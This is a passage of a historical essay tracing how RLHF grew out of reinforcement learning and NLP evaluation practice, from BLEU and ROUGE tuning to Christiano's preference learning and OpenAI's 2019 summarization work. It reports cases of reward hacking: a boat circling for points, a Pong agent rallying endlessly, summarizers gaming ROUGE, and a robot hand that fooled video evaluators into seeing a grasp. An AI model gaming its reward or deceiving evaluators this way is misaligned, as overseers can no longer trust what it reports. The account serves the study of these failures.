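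Running more seeds does not help when the return is accurate but measures the wrong thing. Henderson's team found an example in Swimmer, where the task is to swim forward through a water-like medium. An agent can curl up and flail without swimming properly and still get a return of about 130. In the team's experiments, PPO averaged 107 on this task, and only one of the four algorithms tested averaged above 130. A flailing agent's learning curve rises and levels off like any other, so the team urged researchers to show the learned behavior alongside the returns.

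*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes a famous case of an agent scoring well without doing the intended task. Most people understand the goal of the video game CoastRunners to be finishing a boat race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that points would reflect racing skill and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

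DeepMind (2020) later explained the boat as a case of reward shaping, which means rewarding the agent for intermediate steps so that the real goal becomes easier to learn. Unless these rewards have a particular mathematical form, they can change which policy is best, and here they made circling better than racing. The agent had therefore succeeded by the benchmark's rule. People could call it a failure because they watched it play and already knew what a boat race was for. The remedies OpenAI listed included human feedback on the quality of whole episodes, a very small amount of which might have kept the boat from going in circles. OpenAI framed the matter as a safety problem, which is a reason to consider the safety researchers' own motives, and not only the habits of a field, when explaining the turn to human preferences.

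### Where the two fields really differed

RL had benchmarks as well as rewards. Atari and MuJoCo, like NLP benchmarks, had fixed tasks, agreed scores and published comparisons. Jordan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the RL papers from NeurIPS 2022, a leading conference, and found that 91% of those with experiments relied on performance evaluation. Researchers in both fields competed for the highest scores and tuned their systems heavily to get them, so the use of benchmarks is not one of the differences that matter for preference fine-tuning.

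NLP researchers held out test items, which exposed any model that had merely memorized its training data. RL researchers usually held out nothing and changed only the random seed between runs. Someone with a background in NLP would therefore instinctively ask how a fine-tuned model handles requests it has never seen, while someone with a background in RL would ask whether a repeated run gives the same result.

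The two fields also took their ground truth from different sources. In NLP it came from labels and reference texts that people produced, and researchers knew from experience that people are careless, ambiguous and divided. In RL it was the reward function, which Lambert describes as a static part of the environment that the agent's designer does not control. The reward function could be the wrong one, as in the boat example, but nobody had to estimate it from other people's opinions.

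Probably the most consequential difference was whether anyone expected the score to remain a good measure once systems were optimized for it. In NLP, the test score was normally not used in training. A translation system learned to predict the words of human translations, and its developers computed BLEU afterwards. Optimization for the metric happened slowly, as researchers kept whatever raised it. RL agents were optimized for the score during training itself, so they could exploit any gap between the reward and the designers' intention. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people or systems optimize for it. RL researchers could mostly accept the problem because in a game the score is the goal by definition.

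A reward model combines the two arrangements. Developers fit it to human judgments, which have the same ambiguity NLP had found in its labels, and then use PPO to maximize its output as if it were a game score. Running more seeds, RL's best-known remedy, doesn't show whether that score still reflects human judgments after training. NLP's held-out set doesn't show this either if it contains only the kinds of answers the language model gave before PPO training began.

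The method's main features also have practical explanations, so none of this proves that custom shaped it. Text has no built-in score, so anyone applying RL to it had to construct one. PPO was OpenAI's own algorithm, and Henderson's team had found it and TRPO the most stable of the four they tested, which is reason enough to choose it. Starting from a pretrained model instead of the random policy used in classical RL saved a great deal of trial and error. Custom more likely influenced which doubts occurred to the developers and which experiments they ran before announcing a result. Each field already had its own critics of how results were checked, and the last row below lists their complaints.

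| | Natural language processing | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual score | Accuracy on held-out items, or word overlap with reference texts | Return, averaged over a few seeds |
| Source of truth | Human labels and texts | A reward function in the simulator |
| Tended to miss | Failures outside the test set; correct answers in other words; cost to the user | Luck and tuning; behavior that earns reward without doing the task; failure in a slightly different environment |
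| Complaints from inside the field | Saturated tests, ambiguous labels, rankings that ignore cost and fairness | Too few seeds, unreported settings, little thought about what the tasks represent |

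## Translation and summarization systems trained on their own evaluation scores

NLP researchers were tuning systems to evaluation metrics long before anyone trained a language model on human preferences. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced the method that made this routine in translation. Translation systems of the time produced a list of candidate translations for each sentence and ranked them by a weighted sum of features, such as how likely the English word sequence was. Och's method searched for the weights that gave the top-ranked candidates the best score on a chosen metric, usually BLEU, which measures word overlap with human translations.

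Gradient descent doesn't work for tuning the weights to BLEU, because BLEU depends only on which candidate ranks first, and a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change that. But as the weights move in any one direction, each candidate's total score changes linearly. The algorithm can therefore calculate exactly where one candidate overtakes another, check BLEU on either side of those points, and keep the best setting. Then it translates the sentences again with the new weights, adds any new candidates to the lists, and repeats.

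Och expected that better metrics would "lead directly to improved machine translation quality". Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010), in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, tested this by tuning the same system to different metrics and paying people online to compare the translations of 200 sentences. One metric, TERp, counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, and in earlier studies its scores had matched human judgments better than BLEU's did. But for Chinese, people preferred the BLEU-tuned translations to the TERp-tuned ones 57.5% of the time (p = 0.02). For Arabic, they had no real preference.

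Cer and colleagues concluded that tuning to a metric that agrees with human judges doesn't guarantee better translations. They also warned that a training algorithm could exploit a metric, as would probably happen with BLEU if it had no penalty for short output. But tuning to TERp may have gone wrong because TERp was harder to optimize, rather than because the algorithm exploited it. When they repeated the tuning five times from different random starting points, the BLEU scores of the TERp-tuned systems had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, against 0.3 for the BLEU-tuned ones.

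### Turning a sentence's score into a gradient

The systems that Cer and colleagues tuned had 14 or 16 weights, while the neural networks that replaced such systems in the mid-2010s had millions. These networks learned by gradient descent to predict the next word of a human translation. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) pointed out two differences between this training and the test. During training the network always saw the correct preceding words, but at test time it had to continue from its own, so one early mistake could lead to others. The training loss also measured how well the network predicted single words, while researchers judged the finished text by BLEU or ROUGE.

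Their solution came from RL. They treated the network as a policy, each word as an action and the metric's score for the finished sentence as the reward. The algorithm, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. First the model writes a whole sentence by sampling words from its own probabilities. The metric then compares the sentence with the human reference and returns a single number, r. For each position t in the sentence, the algorithm subtracts a baseline b, an estimate of the score to be expected at that point, and computes

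gradient at position t = (r − b) × (p − c)

Here p lists the model's probabilities for every word in the vocabulary, and c is 1 for the chosen word and 0 for all the others. Suppose the chosen word has a probability of 0.2, the sentence scores 0.30 and the baseline is 0.25. The gradient for the chosen word is 0.05 × (0.2 − 1) = −0.04. Since training moves against the gradient, the word becomes more likely in that context and the other words become less likely. If the sentence had scored 0.15, the gradient would have been +0.08 and the chosen word would have become less likely.

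The metric enters this formula only as a multiplier, so any score can be used, even one that isn't differentiable. But every word shares the score of the whole sentence, so a wrong word in an otherwise good translation is reinforced as much as the right ones. Only averaging over many samples can distinguish them.

REINFORCE also fails if the model starts by choosing words at random. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, random sentences almost never receive a useful reward, and Ranzato and colleagues could not get such a model to converge. They therefore first trained the network to predict words in the usual way. Then they applied REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each sentence and gradually extended it toward the beginning.

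Scores rose on all three tasks that Ranzato and colleagues tried. ROUGE rose from 13.0 to 16.2 on news headlines, and BLEU rose from 17.7 to 20.7 on German-English translation and from 27.8 to 29.2 on image captions. The researchers wrote that their method produced the best generations, but their evidence was these scores and a few sample outputs.

Their headline-generation model trained on ROUGE scored 5.8 on BLEU, well below the 8.2 of the model trained without RL. They took this as proof that one should train on the metric used in the test, but it could equally mean that part of the ROUGE gain had nothing to do with better headlines. Unlike BLEU, the version of ROUGE they used doesn't penalize superfluous words. However, training on BLEU raised both scores, so not all the gains were specific to one metric.

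### Asking people whether the text was better

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) applied the same idea to a much larger system. Because BLEU works poorly on single sentences, they used a variant called GLEU as the reward. GLEU counts the runs of one to four words that the output shares with the reference, divides that count by the total number of runs of those lengths in each text, and takes the smaller fraction. They combined this reward with the ordinary word-prediction objective.

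For English to French, reinforcement learning raised the average BLEU score of a single model from 38.95 to 39.92. For English to German, it raised BLEU by about 0.4 on the development data, but the test score fell from 24.67 to 24.60. The researchers then combined eight French models, which gave a record BLEU score. They also asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

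| English to French | BLEU | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before RL | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after RL | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | not scored | 4.82 |

Wu and colleagues gave three possible reasons why the ratings had not risen with BLEU. The sample was fairly small, the BLEU gain of 0.81 may have been too slight for people to notice, and BLEU may not match what people perceive as quality. The table allows a rough check on the second reason. Between the phrase-based system and the first neural one, BLEU rose by 3.35 points and the rating by 0.59. At that rate, another 0.81 points of BLEU should have added about 0.14 to the rating, but the rating fell by 0.02. The paper gives no margin of error, so it is hard to say whether 500 sentences were enough to detect a difference of 0.14. Because of this doubt, Google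 left RL out of its experiments on production data.

The clearest failure came from summarization. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a system at Salesforce to summarize news articles. Their RL method has the model write two summaries of each article, one by sampling and the other, which serves as a baseline, by always choosing the most likely word. Training makes the sampled summary more probable if its ROUGE score is higher than the baseline's and less probable if it is lower.

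"A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization" compared summarization models trained with ordinary word prediction, RL alone, and a mixture of the two. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| RL only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
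| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The RL-only model had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the least readable summaries. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button starts well but soon breaks down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and ends in stray words and periods. It scored 50 on ROUGE-1, compared with 42 for the word-prediction model's summary. When the reward was ROUGE-2 instead, summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

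Paulus and colleagues had foreseen the danger, since they wrote that a model could game ROUGE without becoming more readable. The mixture was their remedy:

mixed loss = γ × RL loss + (1 − γ) × word-prediction loss

They set γ to 0.9984, which looks lopsided but also compensates for the different sizes of the two losses. The word-prediction term keeps the model close to sentences that people write, a role similar to the KL penalty's in RLHF. Readability recovered to slightly above its original level, but the mixed model's summary still contains an error. It describes Button as a "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is not in the article. The abstract is also a little misleading, because it gives the RL-only model's ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and then says that people judged the summaries to be better, when the summaries they rated favorably came from the mixed model.

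By the middle of 2017, before anyone had applied RLHF to large language models, NLP researchers had evidence that optimizing BLEU or ROUGE could raise the score without improving the text, and could even ruin it. They had this evidence because they also asked people to read the output. Judged by scores alone, the RL-trained French system and the RL-only summarizer would have looked better than the alternatives.

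Translation researchers customarily tested metrics against human judges, which probably helped here. But Ranzato and colleagues did not follow this custom, and Google had a commercial reason to consult raters because it was building a system for its own translation service. The evidence was also limited to fixed formulas for word overlap, so it could not be used to predict how a reward learned from human choices would behave. OpenAI's summarization researchers later compared such a reward directly with ROUGE.

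### Whether the reward caused the gains

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) tested whether the reward caused the gains in BLEU, as researchers in this area had assumed. They pretrained a German-English system and then applied REINFORCE with a reward based on BLEU, which raised its test score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the experiment with a reward of 1 for every output, regardless of quality, the score rose to 30.72.

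Their explanation was that REINFORCE concentrates probability on the words the model already favors, which they called the peakiness effect. Suppose a model gives its favorite next word a probability of 0.9. With a constant reward and no baseline, the algorithm reinforces whichever word it samples. Nine times in ten this is the favorite, and its underlying score goes up by a small step. One time in ten it is another word, and the favorite's score goes down by a step nine times as large. The average change is zero, but training rarely samples from the same context more than a few times, so in most contexts the favorite's score only goes up. Other researchers had already found that sharper distributions can improve the quality of generated text without any new information about what is correct.

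Choshen and colleagues also doubted that RL could correct serious mistakes. In simulations with a realistic vocabulary of about 30,000 word pieces, REINFORCE made the correct word piece the model's first choice within 100,000 steps only if it had started as the second choice. In the real translation system, when the first choice was wrong, the correct one ranked fourth or lower about half the time. RL would therefore mostly improve a model that was already nearly right.

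Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) noted in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that if this were true in general, training on human feedback would be close to useless. They tested two situations, running each RL experiment three times. In the first, they pretrained and fine-tuned the model on the same dataset. The BLEU score started at 34.12, a constant reward left it at 34.13, and the best RL method reached only 34.68. In the second, they fine-tuned the model on a different dataset from the one used for pretraining, so it had much more to learn. The score started at 20.35, and a constant reward again added nothing. Informative rewards raised it to 24.86 with REINFORCE and to 27.08 with minimum risk training, a related method that compares several sampled translations of each sentence.

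Peakiness could not explain these gains, because the constant reward concentrated the probabilities about as much as the informative rewards did. Subtracting a baseline also helped considerably, since it lets training make bad translations less likely as well as making good ones more likely.

The reply's main point, that a reward can teach a model something when there is something left to learn, is convincing. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also suggest that small gains on familiar data may explain why a constant reward did so well in the earlier experiment. That would explain why the two rewards gave similar results, but not why a constant reward added 0.4 points in one laboratory and almost nothing in the other. Because both teams used BLEU as the reward and as the test, their experiments could show whether RL can move a model toward a target, but not whether BLEU was a good target.

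### Learned metrics as rewards

In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) trained a translation system on a different target, BLEURT, a neural network that its developers had tuned to predict human ratings of translations. BLEURT therefore closely resembles a reward model, although research on metrics and research on reward models later developed separately. For each sentence, the system produced ten candidate translations, BLEURT scored them, and training raised the probability of the best relative to the worst.

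BLEURT scores rose on all four language pairs, while BLEU fell on three of them. On Japanese-English, BLEU fell from 28.8 to 20.8, a large drop for that metric, but human raters judged the new translations about level with the old. Across the three pairs they rated, the BLEURT-trained system won on coverage (how much of the original's content survives) in 23% of comparisons and lost in 17%. Fluency was even, and preservation of meaning was almost even, at 24% to 22%.

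Shu and colleagues concluded that optimizing a reward is worthwhile if the metric reflects human preferences. Their ratings support this only weakly. The lead on coverage was about nine sentences out of at most 150 compared, which could easily be chance. A system they trained on a smoothed form of BLEU did better on meaning against the same baseline, winning 26% to 16%. The raters didn't need to know the source language, and mostly judged each translation against the reference. The safer conclusion is that a system can lose eight points of BLEU without getting noticeably worse.

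They also looked for signs that the system was exploiting BLEURT. Among 40 translations where BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had fallen, they judged 25 to be better than before and 5 worse. But they found that BLEURT could be erratic with rare words, giving very different scores to two sentences that differed only in a surname. Further training could have taught the system to exploit such quirks. Their stopping rule would not have caught this, because they kept whichever version of the model scored highest on BLEURT.

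## Learning games and robot tasks from human comparisons, 2017

Translation and summarization researchers had trained systems on scores they knew were rough substitutes for human judgment. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead trained agents on human judgment itself, collected as people's choices between short video clips. They chose games and simulated robot tasks that already had an exact score, hid the score from the agent, and then used it to grade the agent.

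The idea of RLHF predates the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, though researchers often cite that paper as its origin. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea to two groups that independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. The closest earlier systems handled movements with four degrees of freedom and relied on hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues used robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari games that the agent saw only as images.

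### Hiding the score from the agent

Three processes run at the same time. The agent plays, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the reward that a reward model predicts. A person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's play and answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell" for each pair. The reward model learns from these answers.

The reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with each clip's score being the sum of the predicted rewards at every step, of which an Atari clip has 25. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time:

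P(clip 1 preferred) = 0.9 × sigmoid(sum for clip 1 − sum for clip 2) + 0.05

This formula predicts that people will choose the better clip 91% of the time when the gap is 3 points, and at most 95% of the time however large the gap is. A careless click therefore adds at most about 3.0 to the training loss. Without the adjustment, the loss from that click would keep growing with the gap.

The researchers hid the score by blacking out the part of the screen where Atari games display it, along with the speedometer in the driving game Enduro. They also prevented episodes from ending early, because ending a simulation whenever the robot falls over reveals that falling is bad.

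A game scores anything the agent does, including behavior nobody expected. The researchers could therefore compare an agent trained on human choices with one trained on the score itself. Text has no such built-in score, so researchers who later wanted a similar test for language models had to simulate a true reward.

The hidden score also let researchers simulate the labeler with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. If an agent failed even with this perfect labeler, the learning method was at fault, but human labels were the more likely cause when it failed only with people.

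The researchers had partly adjusted the true reward to match what people could see. The standard robot tasks penalize large torques, which are invisible on video, so the researchers removed that penalty. They also gave the contractors written instructions that essentially summarized each game's scoring. For Pong, they told contractors that knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle was good and letting it past their own was bad. The test could therefore show that people can communicate a known goal through comparisons, but not that the method would work when people disagree about the goal.

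### What the hidden score showed

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on 1,400 simulated comparisons did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded behavior that usually leads to reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a walking robot. There, human labels did considerably better, apparently because people were instructed to prioritize standing upright over speed.

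The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons for each. With simulated labels, the agent eventually performed nearly as well as ordinary RL on BeamRider, Pong, Seaquest and Qbert, but never on Breakout or Space Invaders. Human labels usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse.

On Enduro, where the player earns points by overtaking other cars, an agent trained on human feedback outscored one trained on the true score. An agent that acts at random rarely overtakes anything, so the RL algorithm had little to learn from the score, whereas people rewarded any progress toward passing a car. However, the human-trained agent's results were only comparable to those of DQN, an older algorithm trained on the true score, so its advantage reflects the weakness of the baseline as much as the value of human feedback.

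The worst result was on Qbert, in which the player changes the color of blocks by hopping on them. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level. Since simulated labels worked, the researchers suspected that people found the short clips confusing. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's public account of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the system "failed to work at all" on games like Qbert and Breakout. The paper, however, reports substantial improvement on Breakout with simulated labels.

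The curves for simulated labels and ordinary RL average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari, but every curve for real human feedback is a single run. Results in deep RL vary a lot with the random seed, so one run cannot establish that confusing clips caused the Qbert failure, or that better instructions caused the success on Ant. Money probably did not prevent more runs, since the researchers estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labor at the US minimum wage. Time was more limited, so one author labeled two of the robot tasks.

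Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, describes how fragile the method could be. Reimplementing it as a side project took him eight months instead of the three he had planned. When he reran settings that had worked on a very simple task, moving a dot to the center of a square, they succeeded in one run out of three. He also lost a couple of months to a mistake in how his program rescaled rewards and images, during which the reward model still predicted preferences with good accuracy. An NLP researcher checking accuracy on held-out comparisons would have missed the problem, which was obvious from the agent's failure to learn.

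### The endless rally in Pong

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time, using simulated labels, to see which parts mattered. In one version, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. Some of the resulting Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

The simulated labeler made no mistakes, so human error can't explain this. The early comparisons came from unskilled play, and the reward model learned only part of the true reward from them. As the agent improved, it reached situations that no labeler had judged, where the reward model had to extrapolate. Leike and colleagues explain that the model can overestimate the reward in such situations, giving strange behavior a high predicted reward, and they call the result reward hacking. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences"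 concluded that human feedback generally has to be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained new agents from scratch on nine games, using frozen reward models from successful runs. Scores didn't improve significantly in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse, and their game score fell sharply as their predicted reward rose. When labeling continued during training, the labeler could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common, and the researchers found no lasting reward hacking.

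An agent can do well even with a poor reward model. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) pointed out that most researchers had graded only the agent trained alongside the reward model. Using the simulated robot HalfCheetah, they varied the agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons the same. With more training, the original agents scored higher, but new agents trained on the finished reward models scored lower. McKinney and colleagues think that the better-trained agents produced mostly good clips, so the reward models learned little about the bad behavior that new agents start with. Their experiments used only simulated labels and simple tasks, so the result may not hold at a larger scale.

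In the standard recipe for language models, reward model training is finished before RL begins, the same order that failed in Pong. The KL penalty reduces the danger but doesn't supply the missing human judgments.

### Judging a backflip from video

A hidden score is available only for tasks that don't need human feedback. Christiano and colleagues recognized this and set a different standard for goals without a reward function. They described the goal in words, had a person judge how well the agent fulfilled it, and showed videos of the attempts.

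The one-legged Hopper robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. With 800 comparisons, HalfCheetah learned to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although it did this less reliably when the background changed.

There is much less evidence for these behaviors than for the games. The researchers supplied the comparisons themselves and report no independent ratings or success rates. This hardly matters for a backflip, since anyone can watch the video and see whether the robot lands upright. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) calls the task "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. It worked, but they found the resulting flip much less elegant than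 the one trained on human choices.

The same post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so evaluators watching the video mistakenly thought it was grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. With a hidden score, they could have detected the trick automatically, but here someone had to notice it. A confident, wrong answer from a language model can mislead a reader in much the same way.

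### Do people's choices come from a reward function?

To connect human choices to a score, Christiano and colleagues assumed that preferences are "generated by" a reward function, meaning that a person prefers one clip to another whenever the first clip's rewards add up to more. An agent that satisfies such preferences should then earn a high total reward. The assumption holds by design for the simulated labeler, but it is a hypothesis about people.

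In two Pong clips where nobody scores, the paddle might move toward the ball in one and away from it in the other. Both clips have a total game score of zero, so the summed-reward assumption predicts an even split, yet most people would surely choose the first. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives a similar example, in which two clips have the same total reward of −2 but one contains worse decisions. An alternative model bases preferences on regret, meaning how far the behavior in a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that regret described real human choices better than summed reward did. However, Kaufmann and colleagues note that calculating regret requires the optimal policy, which nobody knows in advance.

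The 2017 instructions probably hid some of this problem. They told contractors to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got there, which pushes people toward judging a clip by adding up its events. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes steering people's judgments this way deliberately. It also cites a finding that the main method of fine-tuning language models can be derived from either assumption, so the choice may matter less for text.

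In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) raise the more basic objection that RLHF treats costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable, although the ideas come from different fields and behave differently. In control engineering, a cost is a quantity such as the energy a machine uses, and engineers can often identify its best achievable value. In RL, a reward is a number that depends in a fixed way on the situation and the action. A person's preferences change over time, depend on how the options are displayed, and may shift while the person labels a long series of examples.

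The *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 advised people to weigh a good or an evil by its probability, and Jeremy Bentham later argued that everything in life could be measured on one scale. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if they obey certain axioms. Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s showed engineers how to calculate the best actions when the reward is known. RLHF uses a method derived from Bellman's to maximize a number estimated from people's choices. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says that essentially none of the axioms hold for such choices, and that RLHF uses RL's optimizers without RL's guarantees.

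This objection only slightly weakens the Atari results, because the contractors all followed the same written goal and the games had fixed scores. For the same reason, those results are weak evidence that the method can handle vague or conflicting preferences. A false assumption also does not always do harm. In Enduro, people departed from the game's score by rewarding progress, and the agent benefited. But when Ibarz and colleagues' labelers tried to encourage promising behavior in Breakout and Pong, the reward models became misaligned with the score and the agents did worse.

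### Why AI safety researchers wanted this method

Evaluation practices in RL explain much about how Christiano and colleagues tested their method, including the choice of Atari and MuJoCo, the learning curves and the small number of runs. They don't explain why the researchers hid a usable score from the agent. NLP's practices don't explain it either, since researchers there had been adopting RL to optimize the metrics they already used.

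Concern about AI safety largely motivated the work. The paper's introduction gives examples of tasks, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, for which nobody knows how to write a suitable reward function. It warns that an agent may maximize a crude substitute without doing what people want, and connects this to worries about misalignment between human values and the goals of RL systems. Leike, Martic and Legg presented the work as technical safety research at DeepMind, and OpenAI described it as representative of its own safety team's work. Amodei, a co-author, had joined OpenAI in 2016 and worked there on AI safety, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025). He had also co-written the post about the boat that went in circles.

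Christiano had been writing about training AI on human evaluations since 2015. He saw the method as groundwork for harder cases, in which people would need help from AI systems to judge what an AI had done. At first he considered using only simulated feedback, to show that the amount required was practical, but Amodei persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

Asking a person to reward every action would have taken hundreds or thousands of hours. The main claim of "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" was that using a separate reward model cut the amount of human feedback needed by a factor of roughly 1,000. The paper called this a step toward practical applications and did not claim to have aligned its agents with human values. In mid-2017 Christiano also tried a prototype with small language models, but the results were not promising enough to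 scale up.

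## Summarization from human preferences, 2019 and 2020

Christiano's 2017 trial with small language models had been disappointing, but by 2019 OpenAI had GPT-2, which wrote fluent English. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on people's choices. Three of the eight authors, including Christiano and Amodei, had worked on the Atari and robot experiments, and a fourth, Alec Radford, was the lead author of the GPT-2 paper. The team took the summarization datasets, reference summaries and ROUGE from NLP, and took PPO and the practice of fitting a reward model to human choices from RL.

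Labelers hired through the company Scale AI read a passage and four possible outputs, and picked the best. With four options instead of two, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(people pick option i) = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄))

If one output scores 1 and the other three score 0, the formula predicts that people will pick the higher-scoring output 48% of the time. PPO then maximized the output's score minus the usual KL penalty.

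Ziegler and colleagues began with a known true reward and a simulated labeler, as in the Atari experiments. They trained a classifier to recognize positive Amazon reviews and used its score as the true reward. They then trained a policy to continue passages from books. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, the policy did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's score. They repeated these runs with five seeds.

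After training on 5,000 human choices, the model wrote continuations that labelers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was positive, happy writing, and 86% of the time when it was vivid description. On the first task, labelers also preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time to the one trained on the review classifier. Optimizing the classifier, a convenient automatic measure of positive writing, gave people less of what they wanted than optimizing a model of their choices.

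### Two scores for the same summaries

For summarization, the researchers used 60,000 human choices and two datasets: news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts with the "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") summaries that their writers had added. Following the lesson of the endless Pong rally, they collected labels online, so labelers kept judging the current policy's summaries while it trained. They retrained the reward model 19 times over a run of two million summaries.

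They then evaluated the results with ROUGE, as was customary in NLP, and with human judges. For each of 1,024 articles, three labelers compared summaries, and the majority decided. In the table, ROUGE is the average of the three versions that the paper reports, and the last two columns show how often labelers preferred the summaries of the main model, trained on 60,000 choices, to those of the alternative in that row.

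| Source of the summary | ROUGE, TL;DR | ROUGE, news | Main model's win rate, TL;DR | Main model's win rate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model (60,000 choices) | 11.2 | 28.7 | | |
| GPT-2 without further training | 10.6 | 20.6 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained on reference summaries | 11.9 | 31.1 | 97% | 80% |
| The same, then trained on 60,000 choices | 12.5 | 31.6 | 80% | 74% |
| First three sentences of the text | 11.8 | 31.6 | 45% | 40% |
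| Reference summaries by people | not scored | not scored | 96% | 84% |

The model trained on reference summaries had higher ROUGE scores than the main model on both datasets, but labelers preferred the main model 97% of the time on Reddit posts. A researcher who looked only at ROUGE would have concluded that training on human choices produced worse summaries than ordinary training, while the comparison with reference summaries alone would have suggested that the model wrote far better summaries than people.

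The comparison with the first three sentences rules out the second conclusion. NLP researchers had long used this baseline, called lead-3, because news articles put the important facts first. It requires no training, and labelers preferred it to the main model by 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news. Ziegler and colleagues called it "worrisome" that the main model had beaten the human references, and they examined its summaries.

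### Why labelers rewarded copying

The fine-tuned model mostly copied, with whole sentences from the source making up 71% of its output on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Its copying was selective. On Reddit, it reproduced the first three words of the post 28% of the time overall, but only 0.2% of the time when the post began with a word such as "hi" or "so". It may not have learned this from the reward model, since GPT-2 skipped such openings before any training on human preferences.

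Copying helped keep summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset for statements that the source did not support. For the main model, 26 of the 30 summaries were accurate on Reddit and 29 on news. For the model trained on reference summaries, only 8 and 19 were accurate, because it paraphrased badly, swapping names and joining unrelated sentences. Labelers who preferred the copied text to these paraphrases were often choosing a true summary over a false one, a difference ROUGE could hardly detect.

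Labelers also preferred copied sentences to the reference summaries. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers say they disagreed with this preference because they found the references accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They attribute it to labelers wanting to work fast. The instructions told labelers to reject summaries with information that wasn't in the text, but did not mention copying. Labelers had to read the article closely to check a paraphrase, but they could recognize a copied sentence at a glance, so they could save time with the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

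Online labeling made this hard to catch. Scale typically had about 30 minutes to return each label, and the researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had finished. Scale tested its workers by mixing in questions on which several trusted labelers had already agreed, but these questions all used outputs from the original GPT-2. That model rarely copied whole sentences, so the questions would seldom have shown how a labeler treated copying.

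### Evaluation by the people who supplied the training data

Labelers from the same workforce both trained the models and judged the finished versions. Ziegler and colleagues called this "perilous", because a high win rate then shows only that the model has learned what these labelers pick. Holding out test articles, NLP's usual protection, does not help, because the labelers use the same shortcut when they judge summaries of new articles.

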